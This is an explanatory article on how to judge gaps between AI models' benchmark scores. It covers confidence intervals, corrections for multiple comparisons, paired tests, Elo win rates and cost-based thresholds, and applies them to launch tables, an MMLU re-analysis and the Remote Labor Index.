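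Even the papers that report confidence intervals often use the usual formulas, which make the weak assumption that the items are a random sample. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling for any of their items. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, meaning their developers took items from whatever datasets were easy to get.

Bean and colleagues offer a checklist for new benchmarks. In its statistical part, they ask developers to report the sample size and justify its power, give uncertainty estimates for all main scores, describe any human raters, and use metrics that allow for disagreement about subjective labels. The checklist doesn't mention a threshold of importance, although justifying a benchmark's power requires naming the difference it should detect. NIST's February 2026 notice suggests a further item, which is to state whether an interval describes accuracy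 on the fixed questions or on similar ones.

### A launch table with 113 possible comparisons

Most people learn about a new model from its developer's announcement rather than a conference paper. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, compares the model with up to four others on 14 benchmarks. The table omits confidence intervals, significance tests and the number of items in each benchmark, and refers readers to a separate system card for the methodology.

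It does give some details of the setup. Some scores are listed with the model's effort setting, and according to a footnote, the Claude models mostly ran with their safeguards on. Another footnote states that each lab's scores on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, come from different tasks, which rules out a paired comparison between labs on that benchmark.

One benchmark in the table, AA-Briefcase, has two kinds of score, and a different model leads on each. Fable 5.2 leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% when graded against a rubric, but Opus leads by 1,800 to 1,785 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, a 15-point lead means Opus would win about 52% of the time.

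Announcements also use words to describe the gaps between models. In the summary of its September 2026 system card, Anthropic writes that Claude Mythos 5.1 "substantially outperforms" Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cybersecurity tests it reports. Readers can't check a word like "substantially" unless they know how large a gap it requires.

Confidence intervals would not be hard to add. Meta printed them beside many of the scores in its 2024 Llama 3 report. But intervals would not be enough on their own, because of the number of possible comparisons. The Fable 5.2 table has 15 rows of scores, and comparing every pair of models within each row makes 113 comparisons. Even if no model were better than any other, on average five or six of those differences would be significant at the 0.05 level.

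### Nine models make 36 pairs

The number of comparisons grows faster than the number of models. Nine models on one benchmark make 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs. If all nine are equally good, an average of 1.8 pairs will differ significantly at the 0.05 level, and there is about a 57% chance of at least one such false alarm. (For 36 unrelated tests the chance would be 84%. It is lower here because the pairs share models, so false alarms tend to come in groups.)

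Chance also spreads scores out. If nine equally good models disagree with each other on 16% of 1,000 questions, as A and B do, their top and bottom scores will differ by about 2.7 points on average. A's 3-point lead over B would therefore be weak evidence that A is better if A and B were chosen because they scored highest and lowest of nine models.

There are two common ways to correct for this. Family-wise control limits the probability of making even one false alarm in the whole set of tests. The simplest version, Bonferroni's, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 36 p-values has to be below 0.05/36, or about 0.0014. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but misses fewer real gaps. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next smallest with 0.05/35 and so on, and stops at the first one that is too large. False-discovery control is more lenient.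 It limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results, so a few mistakes are acceptable if there are many correct findings. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

It then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

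Family-wise control suits a ranking better, because a ranking orders every pair of models and one false difference puts a model in the wrong place. A lab that screens 100 changes to a model and will retest the promising ones can use false-discovery control, since the second test will catch most of the mistakes.

### Which neighbours on a leaderboard differ

The July 2026 re-analysis in *evalci* uses the MMLU scores of nine models from the Llama 3 report, which range from 69.4% for Llama 3 8B to 89.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the scores are unusually precise. The analysis tests all 36 pairs of models and applies Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. The next table shows the eight pairs of neighbours in the ranking, with an unpaired 95% interval for each gap and a comparison with a threshold of 1 point, a common convention.

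| Pair | Gap | 95% interval, unpaired | Adjusted p-value | Compared with 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.065 | undecided |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B | 1.8 | 1.05 to 2.55 | 0.0036 | important |
| Llama 3 405B and GPT-4 | 2.2 | 1.4 to 3.0 | 0.0036 | important |
| GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B | 1.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | 0.0036 | undecided |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 | 0.065 | undecided |
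| Nemotron-4 340B and Mixtral 8x22B | 5.7 | 4.8 to 6.6 | 0.0036 | important |
| Mixtral 8x22B and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.2 | 5.2 to 7.2 | 0.0036 | important |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.2 to 2.4 | 0.065 | undecided |

Three of the eight gaps are not significant after the correction. All three have the same adjusted p-value because Holm's method never assigns a smaller adjusted p-value to a larger raw one.

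This result is fragile. None of the three intervals includes zero, so all eight gaps would be significant without a correction. The ordinary formula gives uncorrected p-values of about 0.017, 0.025 and 0.029 for the three gaps. Holm's correction raises all three to about 0.052, which is even closer to the cut-off than the 0.065 that *evalci* calculates by random shuffling. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, all 36 pairs would be significant.

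The test is also unpaired, because only the models' total scores are public. *evalci* points out that this makes three an upper bound on the number of gaps that fail. If the models' item scores had a correlation of only 0.1, all eight gaps would pass Holm's correction, and the correlation between A and B is 0.61. The data therefore probably support the order of these nine models on MMLU, although the published totals can't confirm it.

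Only four of the eight gaps are clearly above 1 point. GPT-4's lead over Llama 3 70B is easily statistically significant after Holm's correction, but its true size could be less than a point, which may be too small to matter.

A printed ranking could show this uncertainty by giving each model a range of ranks. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse. With the results from *evalci*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o would share ranks 1–2, followed by Llama 3 405B at rank 3, GPT-4 at rank 4, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B at ranks 5–6, Mixtral at rank 7, and the last two models at ranks 8–9. Readers who care only about leads above 1 point could require a model's lead to pass a minimum-effect test before counting it as better, which would widen several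 of these ranges.

### Fable 5.2 on freelance projects

One of the largest leads in the Fable 5.2 table is on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable scored 41.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 20.8%. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark to measure how much paid remote work AI agents can do. Its 240 projects come mostly from professionals on freelance platforms, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. Three people judge whether the AI's work on each project is at least as good as what a professional delivered, and the majority decides. The score, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls the automation rate, is the share of projects that meet this standard.

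Mazeika and colleagues write that they keep 230 of the projects private for scoring, but the published percentages fit counts out of 240. By that reckoning, Fable completed 99 projects and Astra 50. The gap is 20.4 points, with an unpaired standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4125 \times 0.5875}{240} + \frac{0.2083 \times 0.7917}{240}} \approx 4.1 \text{ points}$$

The 95% interval for Fable's lead over Astra is about 12.3 to 28.5 points. A paired interval would require knowing how many projects both models completed, but the totals limit what it could be. If Fable completed every project that Astra did, the paired interval runs from 15.3 to 25.5. If they had no completed project in common, it runs from 10.8 to 30.0. The lead is therefore above 10 points in either case, allowing only for uncertainty from the choice of projects. It would also remain significant after a Bonferroni correction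 for all 113 pairs in the table.

Fable completed about twice as many projects as Astra, but it failed on only 26% fewer. Which figure is more useful depends on the buyer. Suppose a buyer gives every project to an AI first and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. Each additional project the AI completes saves one freelancer's fee, so the threshold δ is the extra cost of using Fable on a project divided by that fee.

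The choice of fee matters a lot. The average project in the benchmark cost $633 and the median one $200. But the average fee is misleading if AI agents mostly complete the cheaper projects. In the 2025 tests, six agents had 25 successes between them, and from the published earnings these were worth about $230 each. With a fee of $230, the thresholds are:

| Extra cost of Fable per project | δ | Compared with 12.3 to 28.5 points |
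|---|---|---|
| $20 | 8.7 points | important |
| $50 | 21.7 points | undecided |
| $100 | 43.5 points | negligible |

A 20-point lead can therefore be too small to justify a higher price. Fable is the better choice if it costs up to about $28 more per project than Astra, and Astra is the better choice if Fable costs over about $66 more. Between those amounts, the data don't show which is the better choice. The cost of checking the work has little effect on the choice, because the buyer has to check every result from either model.

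Anthropic gives Fable's price per token, but the table doesn't show how much either model spent on a project, and the amounts could differ by $100. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Center for AI Safety's July 2026 tests, the older Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, while the other models could spend up to $50. Fable 5 also had time to complete only 218 of the 240 projects. It scored 16.1% on those, so its score on the full set could have been from 14.6% to 23.8%.

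A buyer would also want to know which software each agent worked with and who graded the results. In July, the agents used a second AI agent as a critic to inspect the work and send it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety also tried an automated judge, which overestimated GPT-5.5's score by a factor of almost three. Human graders are more reliable, but perhaps less so than you would think from how often they agree. Mazeika and colleagues report that their graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but the agents were failing on nearly every project at that point, and two graders who each passed a random 3% of projects would also have agreed about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI's work becomes more complex.

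Finally, a buyer who wants to stop using freelancers altogether needs an absolute standard as well as the gap between two systems. Fable still failed on 59% of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) applied such a standard to six models, using real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

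### Leads of a point or two

The Fable 5.2 table reports each lead as a pair of percentages, so the smallest leads look just like the large ones. On Chartography, a test of reading charts, Fable scored 73.4% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 72.5%. If the two models disagreed on 16% of the items, this 0.9-point gap would be significant only with about 7,600 items or more. The table doesn't give the number of items.

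Another row suggests that a gap of this size may mean little. On Terminal-Bench-Science, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, but they are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has stronger safeguards, which may have caused it to fail a few more tasks. The 0.7-point difference could also be due to chance.

Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* makes such gaps easier to judge by printing a margin of error next to each score. On APEX-Agents, which consists of long tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting, the top five are:

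| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% ± 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% ± 4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% ± 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% ± 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% ± 5.1 |

If these are 95% margins, the unpaired interval for Sonnet's 2-point lead over Opus 5.5 runs from −4.8 to 8.8 points. With the same correlation as between A and B, a paired interval would run from about −2.2 to 6.2. The lead would be statistically significant only if the correlation were above 0.91. On this evidence, a company that already uses Opus 5.5 has little reason to switch unless Sonnet is cheaper. In that case it needs a non-inferiority test, which Sonnet would pass with a margin of 3 points because the lower end of the paired interval is above −3.

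Larger gaps in this table are uncertain too. Sonnet's 6.9-point lead over Fable 5.1 is barely significant in an unpaired test, while Opus 5.5, which ranks between them, doesn't differ significantly from either. This often happens in rankings, so models can't always be sorted into separate tiers. After Holm's correction for the ten pairwise comparisons, even the 9.7-point gap between first and fifth place is not quite significant. A paired analysis might well change that, but it would need the results for each task.

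Elo gaps also need to be converted to win rates before anyone can judge them. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) reports ratings from 55 tasks in which models build interactive 3D scenes. Sonnet 5.5 has 1,204 points and Opus 5.5 has 1,202. On the usual Elo scale, Sonnet's two-point lead corresponds to winning 50.3% of comparisons. Fable's 67-point lead over Sonnet corresponds to about 60%, and their 95% intervals (1,246 to 1,297 for Fable and 1,176 to 1,232 for Sonnet) don't overlap.

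### A short report on A and B

A useful report doesn't have to be long. The company that uses B could publish its comparison like this:

Model A scored 72.5% and model B 69.5% on the same 1,000 questions, with one answer per question and the same prompt and settings. Both models were right on 630 questions, only A on 95, only B on 65, and neither on 210. A leads by 3.0 percentage points (95% paired interval: 0.5 to 5.5), which is about 10% fewer errors. This was the only comparison planned. Before the test, the company calculated that switching to A would pay for itself if A's true lead was above 2.0 points, because over 600,000 tasks A costs $24,000 more, including the cost of the move, and each error costs about $2. A is probably better than B, but the test doesn't settle whether its lead is large enough to justify the switch. The best estimate is a gain of $12,000 from switching, with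 a range from a loss of $18,000 to a gain of $42,000. If the true lead is 3 points, a test on about 9,900 questions would have an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds the threshold. The interval covers the choice of questions and the randomness of the answers, but not other prompts or software, faulty answer keys, or differences between these questions and the company's own tasks.
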